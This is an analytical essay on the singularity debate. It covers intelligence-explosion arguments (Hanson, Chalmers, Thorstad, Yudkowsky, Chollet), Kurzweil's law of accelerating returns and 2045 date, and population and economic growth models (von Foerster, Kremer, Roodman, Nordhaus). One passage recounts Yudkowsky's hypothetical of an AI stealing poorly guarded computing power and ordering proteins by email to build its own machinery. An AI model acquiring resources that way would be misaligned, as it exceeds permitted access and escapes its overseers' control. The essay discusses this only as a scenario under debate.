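Hanson had attacked the proportionality thesis in the 1998 debate on Vinge's ideas, twelve years before Chalmers named it. He thought many people imagined an engineer that keeps redesigning itself, becoming 1 percent smarter each round. If the task never gets harder, each round takes about 1 percent less time than the last. If the first round takes a month, infinitely many rounds take a total of 101 months, or less than eight and a half years.

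Hanson objected that people make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and further years of schooling eventually add less and less to a student's productivity. Average IQ scores had risen dramatically over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design as the engineers improved. This last example is his best, since computers were already helping to design better computers and this had not led to runaway growth.

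Chalmers replies to such worries that a 10 percent gain in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10 percent. His evidence is that Alan Turing's relatively small advantage in design ability over an average person enabled him to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing of importance.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad makes three objections to this example. It comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it cannot show that returns stay high later. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Finally, the thesis is about designers that build better designers, and it is far from obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.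 Thorstad is right on all three points, and without the example Chalmers has little more than a plausible guess.

Thorstad then argues that the guess is probably wrong. A singularity would require rapid growth to last while machine intelligence multiplied by ten several times over. He thinks such an unusual prediction needs very strong evidence, and that the evidence points the other way. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen, and Moore's law survived only because companies put in vastly more labour and money. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish to catch go first. The pond is the same whoever is fishing, so he does not think AIs doing research could escape the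 problem.

Machines could still put in more hours. As Thorstad himself notes, falling productivity means that a fixed amount of research yields less, which leaves open how much research machines could supply. In the chip industry, people had to supply the extra effort, and better chips did not increase their number. If better AI produces more and better AI researchers, effort grows with each success. The outcome then depends on whether effort grows faster than the problems get harder, and evidence from drug and crop research cannot show whether it will.

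He also argues that performance rises more slowly than computing power. Decades of exponential growth in computing brought only linear gains in the playing strength of chess and Go programs, and much the same happened in protein folding and weather forecasting. Transistor counts on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who thinks intelligence is proportional to hardware must therefore say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and explain what that means. This is a good argument against measuring intelligence by hardware. The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so linear gains in Elo mean exponential growth in those odds.

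Yudkowsky agrees with the critics that the dispute is about how much further a system improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. He explains it using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to by splitting uranium atoms, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no delay, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

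Yudkowsky warns that uranium is not intelligent and that the reactor proves nothing about AI. He uses it to sort out the positions people hold:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Each step takes exponentially more effort than the last. Even millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one.
- **Combustion (k just above 1).** AI gradually speeds up an economy that already reinvests its gains, and no single system outweighs billions of people. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson.
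- **Explosion (k well above 1, without long delays).** An AI rewrites its own software or gets hold of more computers, and improves a great deal before it has to wait for anyone to build a new chip factory.

He favours the last of these, and his main evidence is human evolution. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains do not seem to have become drastically harder to find. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified. It is evidence against a sharp rise in difficulty just below the human level. But it does not show how an AI's gains would continue above that level, because natural selection did not get better at improving brains as brains improved, and the fossil record has no examples above the human level. A direct test would have to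 measure how much AI research speeds up as AI improves.

### Minds that have to wait for the world

Even if designing better minds stayed easy, other things might still slow a superintelligence down. For this reason, More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that a superintelligence would need to run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything on a large scale, it would also need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them much slower than itself. He wrote that businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw a clear rise in productivity, because firms had to reorganise first.

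Thorstad points out that if a process has ten equally long steps and nine become instantaneous, the whole process runs only ten times faster, because the last step takes as long as ever. Mining, building factories and generating power could each be the slow step in self-improvement that depends on them.

Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent system, unlike a pile of uranium, would look for ways around obstacles. It would buy whatever resource was cheapest, and might steal poorly guarded computing power. In his scenario, the AI first improves itself as far as existing computers allow, becoming clever enough to order custom proteins from laboratories by email and use them to build its own molecular machinery. This is possible in principle, but it assumes that the AI could work out nearly everything in advance, because each failed batch of proteins would mean another wait for the laboratory.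 More's objection is therefore weak against an explosion in mathematics or software, where a machine can test its ideas internally, but strong against one in biology or manufacturing.

In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, went further and argued that an intelligence explosion is impossible. *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* rejects the idea of a "brain in jar" that can become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. Chollet wrote that every intelligent system is specialised, and that the human mind is specialised in being human. He argued that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild, without human culture, do not develop human intelligence. He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible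 problems.

The theorem is the weakest part of his case. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called it trivial and was annoyed to see anyone use it to draw conclusions about AI. Yudkowsky explains why in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017). The theorem's "all possible problems" include worlds without any patterns, where a coin that has landed heads a thousand times is no more likely to do so again. In the actual world, some methods are more general than others. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance is ideal for one coin and useless for most others. A rule that learns from past tosses does almost as well on that coin after a few hundred tosses, and it also works for a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time. If the tosses repeat in a pattern such as heads, tails, tails, a person can do better still by noticing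 it.

Chollet's point about culture is harder to answer. Yudkowsky replies that children have always grown up among other people, so evolution had no reason to produce a mind that could develop alone, but engineers might build one. He cites AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that began by learning from a huge collection of human Go games. Less than two years later, its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without those games and far surpassed human level after three days of playing against itself. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without accumulated human knowledge. But a computer can simulate any game of Go exactly and determine who won, while medical researchers have no comparable simulation of the human body.

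Another of Yudkowsky's examples supports Chollet's view more than his own. He says that someone from 1517 could look at the design of an air conditioner and not see that it would cool a house. This is true, but people in 2017 had five centuries of additional knowledge and tools, not better brains. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, which is how well an individual can think, from "techne", a broader problem-solving power that can also come from tools and other technology. Techne can grow enormously while intelligence stays the same. Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and chimpanzees is better, since no amount of access to human libraries would make a chimpanzee an engineer. Some gains in ability require a better mind rather than better knowledge and tools, and Good's argument is only about those gains.

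### Why this camp rejects other measures

If techne can transform the world by itself, the speed of that transformation could define the singularity. Followers of Good and Vinge reject this definition because they think it mistakes a possible effect for the cause. In his 1998 replies, Vinge described very rapid change as just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. He agreed with Nick Bostrom that even nanotechnology, the ability to build things atom by atom, would not bring a singularity without greater minds. Without them, tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off. Vinge used this idea in stories set in a region of space he called the Slow Zone, where all technical progress stops within a few centuries and people look back on the present as "the era of failed dreams".

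Yudkowsky applies the same distinction to one of Hanson's economic models. In it, an economy that can copy human minds into computers, and so manufacture skilled workers as easily as machines, doubles in size in a matter of months. Yudkowsky finds this startling but does not count it as an intelligence explosion, because the model contains no one smarter than the smartest people alive today, and so no one who might invent something smarter still. Vinge thought much the same about the copied minds. If people only ran them faster, they would be weakly superhuman to the outside world but would not become much greater within themselves. An economy of such minds could make a thousand years' worth of inventions in a very short time, but on this view it would produce only what people would eventually have invented anyway.

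## The view that the pace of technological change defines the singularity

Ray Kurzweil defines the singularity by the speed of technological change, which followers of Good and Vinge treat as a side effect of greater intelligence. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that evolution and technology are a single process that has been speeding up since life began.

### The law of accelerating returns

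Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns starts from a feedback loop, in which the best methods from one stage of progress help to create the next. DNA provided a way to record the results of evolution, and engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. In a second loop, people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the growth rate itself rises. This is why Kurzweil expected double-exponential growth.

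Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off near its limit. But he holds that a new technology takes over when the old one stalls, so growth across the whole series remains exponential. Rabbits that colonise a new habitat eventually run out of food, but he argues that an evolutionary process draws on its own earlier results and the variety of its surroundings, which do not run out in the same way. He thought the physical limits of matter and energy would not constrain this growth until after the twenty-first century.

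Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. This total counts each decade at the rate reached by its end (20 + 40 + 80 and so on, up to 10,240). The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has defined a "year of progress" as a unit. Kurzweil's law is only as well supported as his measurements, which were mainly of the price of computation and the gaps between great events.

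### Computation per dollar

Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation, on 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. Growth continued as the hardware changed from electromechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits, although Moore's law covers only integrated circuits. The points curved upward on a chart where exponential growth makes a straight line. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over. He projected double-exponential growth, which would never make computing power infinite.

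This is the best evidence for the law, because the price of a calculation does not depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as progress. But Kurzweil's own later figures contradict the double exponential. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, and that the figure was doubling about every sixteen months. The formula he had fitted to twentieth-century data implies a rise of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times the actual growth, with the doubling time falling from fourteen months to eleven. The new book's chart shows a roughly straight line, which means ordinary exponential growth at a steady rate. It is still extraordinary that this trend has lasted more than eighty years.

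### How Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045

Kurzweil's threshold compares new computers with all human brains. He estimated in 2001 that a brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection makes 200 calculations a second. This gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second for one brain, and roughly 10^26 for ten billion people. The rest of the argument, which AI Impacts has reconstructed from the 2005 book, runs:

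1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy at least 10^17 calculations a second.
2. The world will by then spend $1 trillion a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000. Each year's new machines will therefore provide at least 10^26 calculations a second, about as many as all human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations a second. Each year's new machines will then provide a billion times as many as all human brains.

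Getting from step 1 to step 3 takes thirty doublings in about thirteen years, or one every five months. Even from the top of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s, which is a thousand times the figure in step 1, it would take a doubling every eight months. At the sixteen-month doubling time he now reports, reaching step 3 would take between 27 and 40 years, depending on the starting figure, which moves the date to between about 2060 and the early 2070s. The 2045 date therefore depended on double-exponential growth, and Kurzweil has kept the date without assuming that growth.

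Errors in the estimate of the brain matter much less. If a brain does ten times as much computing as Kurzweil thought, the date moves by four to five years at the current rate. His larger assumption is that calculations amount to intelligence. Kurzweil agrees that hardware needs the right software, and argues that brain research is growing exponentially and will supply it. AI Impacts objects that he never compares the speed of software progress with that of hardware, so he has not shown that the software would be ready in time. It also sees no clear reason why the disruption should come when machines reach a billion times human capacity rather than when they first match it, in the early 2030s. The billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper bound, a point by which something disruptive should already have happened.

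### The gaps between milestones

Kurzweil's evidence from before computers is the shrinking gaps between major events. The first steps of life took billions of years, the main changes of the Cambrian explosion tens of millions, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands. Early technologies such as fire and the wheel took tens of thousands of years. By the year 1000 a major shift in technology took a century or two, and by 2001 only a few years. His 2005 book supports this with charts of milestones from fifteen sources that he described as independent.

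The data came from the physicist Theodore Modis, who was unhappy with what Kurzweil did with them. Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, explained that he had collected fourteen lists of milestones and that they were not all independent. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" came with dates for the whole history of the universe. The Nobel laureate Paul Boyer had supplied a list without dates, so Modis added them, and another list was Modis's own guesswork. Some of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Kurzweil's fifteenth "independent" source was an average that Modis had made of thirteen of the others. (Boyer had also listed two future milestones. In the first, humans devastate other species and the environment, and in the second, humans disappear.)

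The spacing of the milestones is a deeper problem. To turn the lists into a curve, Modis had to assume that all the milestones were about equally important (Modis, 2024, *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*). But people know the recent past in more detail, so they list more of its events. If a historian picks one event from about a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from 10 million and so on, down to ten years ago, each gap is a tenth of the one before, and change seems to speed up towards the present. A historian who did the same in 1500 would have found change speeding up towards 1500. Technology clearly did change faster after 1800 than in the Middle Ages, but a list like this cannot show by how much.

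Some of the milestone trend's predictions can also now be checked. Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, calculated that an exponential trend required new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but saw none. Counting from the internet, which Modis dates to 1995, each gap is about half the previous one. Halving gaps add up to a finite total, as they did for the hyperbola, so the trend required infinitely many milestones before about 2022. That did not happen, even though deep learning could reasonably be counted as a milestone Modis missed.

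### S-curves and their successors

Modis prefers the logistic function, the standard equation for an S-curve. He argues, correctly, that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil agrees that his own curves must level off eventually, but he and Modis disagree about how far away the ceiling is.

Modis tried to estimate how much growth remains in a curve that already looks explosive. He judged that world population first looked explosive in 1950, at 28 percent of its final ceiling, US oil production at about 10 percent and Moore's law at about 3 percent. He inferred that such a curve has less than a hundredfold growth left. This would limit supercomputers to under 10^25 calculations a second even if the trend held until 2045, whereas Kurzweil expected computing to pass 10^50. The percentages have no firm basis, however, because an exponential looks explosive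 at whatever point the observer chooses, as Modis himself shows in the same article. His oil example has also failed, since annual US production passed its 1970 peak in 2018. Shale drilling had started a new curve after the old one turned down, much as Kurzweil's theory would predict.

In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) gives a better reply to the idea of a chain of S-curves. He accepts that a new curve may begin where an old one ends, but says that periods of slow growth separate them. Kurzweil's computing data, however, show no long lull in the twentieth century. In other technologies, a new curve sometimes never begins. A comment on *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that the rapid rise in the top speed of aircraft and spacecraft ended once people reached space, while DNA sequencing suddenly began to improve several times faster than before. The four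 successful transitions between curves in computing are good evidence about computing, but they do not establish a law for technology in general.

### The exchange with Allen and Greaves

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *MIT Technology Review*. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require a massive acceleration in science.

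They expected the opposite, because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they write that the more deeply scientists study a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Evolution has shaped each structure in the brain for a particular job, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their conclusion that the brain is getting harder to understand as people learn more about it.

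In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, since the article cited only the 2001 essay and did not answer the book's arguments. Kurzweil also argued, in a blog passage quoted by Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, that the brain must be far simpler than it looks because its design is in the genome. The genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, and he considered that much complexity manageable.

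The genome argument shows that a short set of instructions can produce a brain, given a cell to carry them out and years of experience to learn from. It doesn't show that anyone can work out how the finished brain thinks, so the complexity brake still applies to neuroscience. AI engineers avoided the brake by writing fairly short programs that learn and training them on enormous amounts of data. This produced capable systems whose inner workings the engineers still only partly understand. The approach is closest to building an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves were probably right about how hard it is to understand a mind, but overestimated how much of that understanding people would need to make one.

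### Innovations per person

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist who worked for the US Navy, tested whether technological change was accelerating by counting inventions. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each year by the world's population. The rate followed a bell curve, with a fitted peak in 1873, rather than the exponential rise expected if each advance makes the next one easier. US patents per resident peaked in 1916. Huebner estimated that technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit by 2004 and would reach 95 percent in 2038.

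The patent record departs from a bell curve. Reason's *Creative Accounting* notes that the rate fell by half by 1985 and then recovered to 75 percent of its peak by 1999. The list of events has the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones, because it gives every entry equal weight, including 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions. Huebner argues that such entries inflate the recent figures and that the true decline is steeper. He has a point, since a bias towards recent events should hide a decline rather than produce one.

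But the rate of innovation per person can fall while overall progress speeds up. Huebner's list has more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth, and the rate fell only because population grew faster than the number of innovations. His count is therefore stronger evidence against Kurzweil's mechanism than against the claim that technology speeds up. It suggests that progress continued because there were more inventors, not because invention became easier. Huebner also allowed that the limit might be the human brain rather than technology, and named AI among the inventions that could reverse the decline.

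### AI development as overlapping S-curves

In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) apply the S-curve objection to AI itself. They fitted three overlapping logistic curves, one for each wave of AI research, to the cumulative number of notable AI systems built between 1950 and 2023. The curves are steepest in 1957, 1993 and 2024. The model predicts that the current wave will level off between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, with about twice as many systems by 2040 as in 2023. A single S-curve fitted to the number of AI papers from 2008 to 2023 gave similar dates. Jin and colleagues conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

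The data cannot support that conclusion. They count systems and papers, not what the systems can do, so a program that plays draughts counts as much as one that proves theorems. The count could level off while abilities kept rising. The model also places the turning point of the current wave in 2024, after its data end, and an S-curve that has not yet turned is very hard to tell from one with a much higher ceiling. Jin and colleagues also tested a rival curve, the log-periodic power law, which builds up to a critical date at which it breaks down. It explained 99.95 percent of the variation in the total, against 99.96 percent for the three S-curves, although its percentage errors were larger.

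The fitted ceilings lend Kurzweil some support. They are about 15 systems for the first wave, 63 for the second and 1,665 for the third. Each wave was several times larger than the one before, and the ratio grew, as expected from his chain of S-curves. The forecast of a slowdown assumes that no fourth wave comes in time, and the model cannot predict whether one will.

### How the dated predictions have turned out

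Kurzweil's least accurate predictions have been his dates for hardware and everyday life. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that by 2009 computers would disappear from view, and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto the retina. Fast wireless connections did spread, but people look at handheld screens. Computerwoche's *Ray Kurzweil* lists his predictions that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second in 2020 and that computers would simulate an entire human brain in 2025. No one has simulated an entire human brain. Nvidia's RTX 3080 graphics card cost $699 in 2020 and made about 30 trillion ordinary calculations a second, less than a two-hundredth of the predicted amount per dollar. The gap is smaller, but still there, if we count the simpler arithmetic that neural networks can use.

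His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 has held up much better. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reported objections from neuroscientists and AI researchers that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to build it. As Kurzweil recounts in his 2024 book, experts surveyed in 2018 expected it around 2060, but by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had reached 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026. But he was wrong about the method. He expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain, with the help of microscopic robots that would scan it from inside by 2030.

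These results count against the view that computation per dollar measures progress towards the singularity. Computing became cheaper much more slowly than Kurzweil expected, yet AI has stayed close to his schedule. Companies spent far more on computing and researchers found better algorithms, neither of which is captured by the price of a calculation.

### Whether a fast enough trend is sufficient

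Kurzweil defines the singularity as the point when technical progress is so fast that unenhanced human intelligence can't follow it. This definition doesn't mention superintelligence. It could mean that no individual can keep up with all of technology, in which case the singularity happened long ago. It could also mean that even specialists can't keep up with their own fields. In that case, machines would have to be doing most of the inventing, because inventors generally have at least some grasp of what they have just made.

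Those machines would not have to be superintelligent. The copied human minds in Hanson's economic model could be enough if they ran fast enough. Kurzweil expects machines to redesign themselves and become far more intelligent, but his definition requires only that research is no longer limited by human speed. A world could meet his definition, though not Good's, even if no mind in it were better than the best human one.

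## The view that economic and population growth should be the measure

Some economists look for the singularity in world population or economic output because these are easier to measure than progress. Nobody can say how much change makes up a "year of progress", and a historian can make history seem to speed up by choosing which events to list. These economists usually measure output by inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year.

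Population and economic output both have long records. Ancient China and Rome held censuses, and scholars have pieced together rough figures for much earlier times. Output also weights each technology by what people will pay for its products. Nordhaus (2017) points out in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* that machines process information millions of billions of times faster and more cheaply than the best human calculators of the nineteenth century, but that consumers cannot eat electronic output. On this view, a technology transforms the world only when it changes what people produce and consume.

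The economist William Nordhaus places the economic singularity at the point where output grows by more than 20 percent a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in under four years, while the world economy, which grows by about 3 percent a year, takes more than twenty.

### The population formula that reached infinity in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted this curve to them:

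N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The power of 0.99 makes little difference, so N is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, and it becomes infinite when no time is left. They gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026, and David Roodman takes this as a sign that they were joking (*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, 2020).

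They had a serious argument, though, that a larger human population might grow faster because people can communicate and cooperate to cope better with nature, whereas animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, which slows their growth. In the growth model from the first section, the formula has an exponent p of about 2.01, so it is almost exactly a hyperbola. It fitted the population estimates with a typical error of 7 percent.

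| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion |

For more than thirty years, the world had more people than the formula predicted. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the 2026 date. But the formula also predicted that the growth rate would keep rising, from 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. The real rate peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since halved. It fell below the formula's rate in the 1970s, about twenty years before total population fell below the formula's total, so anyone who watched only the total would have noticed the failure much later.

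Population growth slowed because women had fewer children, about 2.5 each in the late 2010s compared with 5 in the early 1950s. *End of the world in 2026?* faults the formula for leaving out finite resources, but scarcity is a poor explanation for the slowdown because birth rates fell while most people were getting richer and better fed. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, cites a better explanation from the economist Oded Galor, which is that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

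### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why such a simple curve had worked for so long. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, which is not true of a plough. A population twice as large has about twice as many people who might think of something useful, so its technology should improve about twice as fast. Better technology produces more food. In a society close to subsistence, the extra food hardly raises incomes but allows more children to survive, and those children later have ideas of their own.

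If the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, and population keeps pace with technology, then the growth rate of population is proportional to population, which gives the curve with p = 2. Kremer fitted the model to population estimates going back a million years, and Roodman reports a result equivalent to an exponent of 2.2.

Estimates of Stone Age populations are largely guesswork, but Kremer also had evidence that did not depend on them. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. By 1500, the more land and people a region had started with, the more advanced its technology was, as the theory implies.

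The feedback loop between economic and population growth broke when higher incomes stopped leading people to have more children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman’s model of economic growth* explains that if ideas also get harder to find, steady growth requires an exponentially growing population, and growth can accelerate only if more output leads to more people. Such models would explain why growth has not sped up since 1880. AI could restore this loop, because an economy that can turn its output into machines that do research no longer depends on births.

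### Hanson's growth modes

In 2000 Robin Hanson described the same history as a sequence of exponentials. In his account, the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. The shift to farming made growth about 280 times faster, and the shift to industry about 60 times faster. A third jump of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's own statistical fit suggested a doubling time measured in days. Roodman adds that a singularity would result if ever faster growth modes kept following one another, even though growth within each mode is exponential.

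Two jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third, and the pattern alone cannot show what would cause it. Hanson had looked for a cause in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), where he worked out what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power. He found it hard to see how any single invention could do this, though he thought all the new technologies of the next century and a half might together. His best candidate for a cause is the copied human minds in his later economic model.

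### Roodman's date of 2047

Roodman worked for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI, among other causes. He fitted a growth curve to world output rather than population because he thought output was a better sign of the capacity to innovate. His figures run from $1.6 billion a year in 10,000 BCE to $74 trillion in 2019.

He added random shocks to the equation to represent events such as the Black Death or the invention of the wheel a thousand years early. In one run, output exploded before 3000 BCE, while in others it still hadn't by 5000 CE. He had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable. Starting from 2019, however, the fitted model gave a 1 in 10^69 chance that output would never explode. The median date for the explosion was 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

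Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it might shoot upwards, perhaps because of AI, or collapse. He does not expect output to become infinite.

The range from 2031 to 2063 understates the uncertainty about the date because it assumes the model has the right form. The data are also less independent of Kremer's than they appear. Most people before 1800 lived near subsistence, so the early output figures are largely population estimates multiplied by a fixed income. The first figure is 4 million people at $400 each. Roodman himself found that growth was faster in the nineteenth century, and slower since 1990, than the model could easily explain.

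The gap has widened since he wrote. If output followed a curve with his exponent of about 1.55 and reached infinity in 2047, it would grow by 6.5 percent a year in 2019 and by about 9 percent in 2026. The world economy has grown by about 3 percent a year over that period. Growth would now have to speed up sharply for an explosion to happen by 2047.

### Bottlenecks

Whether AI could cause such a break depends largely on how well machines can substitute for the other inputs to production. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how strongly buyers switch to an input when it becomes relatively cheaper. As an input's price falls, its share of total spending grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In the second case, the inputs that did not get cheaper come to make up most of the cost.

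The economist William Baumol described this second case in the 1960s, using the performing arts as his example. A string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has risen. Concerts therefore become more expensive compared with factory goods.

A small example shows how this limits growth. Suppose machines start with nine-tenths of an economy's costs and human work with one-tenth, and the elasticity is 0.5. Then output is

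Y = 1 / (0.9/M + 0.1/H)

where M is the amount of machine work and H the amount of human work. Both start at 1, and H stays there.

| Machine work (M) | Output (Y) | Human work's share of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 99% |
| no limit | 10 | 100% |

If human work initially made up only 1 percent of costs, output could grow a hundredfold. People who expect full automation reply that if the economy needed no human work, output could grow without limit. Nordhaus illustrates this with aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none, as with drones, raises it infinitely.

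Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, economists who study automation, argue that innovation also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage. Nordhaus answers that superintelligent machines would automate tasks faster than anyone could invent them.

The arithmetic supports the reply, but full automation is a very demanding condition. Nordhaus's examples of what AI would have to take over include reading bedtime stories to children and selecting presidential candidates. People may want a human for some of these tasks, however good the machine is. Energy, land and raw materials could also become bottlenecks once labour no longer is. Nordhaus is optimistic about this, because the energy a computer needs for each calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the 1940s. But computing is an unusually favourable case. Melting a tonne of steel, for example, takes a certain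 minimum of energy, whatever the design of the furnace. Full automation would therefore allow much more growth, but not unlimited growth.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus modelled the approach to an economic singularity. In his model, the amount of labour is fixed, capital becomes 10 percent more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25. Capital slowly takes over production, and after about 70 years growth becomes extremely fast. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their wages are rising by 200 percent a year by year 80. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* observes that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes.

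Output in this model eventually grows double-exponentially but never becomes infinite, so Nordhaus needed his 20 percent threshold to say when the singularity arrives.

He then checked US data up to about 2015 for signs of this process. One of the seven tests concerns consumer demand, and the other six concern production.

| What Nordhaus tested | What an approaching singularity requires | What the data showed | Result |
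|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer demand | Shoppers spend a growing share of their money on goods whose prices fall fastest | Across 89 categories since 1929, that share fell slightly, slowing growth by about 0.1 points a year | Negative |
| Substitution of capital for labour | An elasticity above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity | Growth speeds up | Growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0 percent a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
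| Capital's share of income | It rises towards 100 percent | It rose by almost half a point a year after 2000, and would reach 80 percent around 2100 | Positive |
| Capital compared with output | The ratio rises ever faster | The ratio fell slowly | Negative |
| Information capital, such as computers and software | It becomes nearly all of the capital stock | Its share rose, though the share of computers and related equipment fell recently; 80 percent is over a century away | Positive |
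| Hidden progress in information technology | Productivity speeds up in the industries that use the technology, even if statisticians miss its improvement | No broad speed-up | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near, and he was clearly right about the economy of 2015. His estimate that it was a century or more away is much weaker, because he extended two trends in straight lines when the hypothesis he was testing is that such trends speed up. His tests are also designed to detect machines replacing labour gradually over decades, so they would give little warning of an AI that learned to do most jobs within a few years.

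### How far the models disagree

Later models of growth with AI give very different results, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how much of the work AI will do. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would profitably take over or assist with tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP, and would cut their cost by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade. In 2023 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered AI that could replace human labour almost everywhere. They thought it plausible that the world economy would then grow about ten times as fast as it does today, but that high confidence in this was unwarranted.

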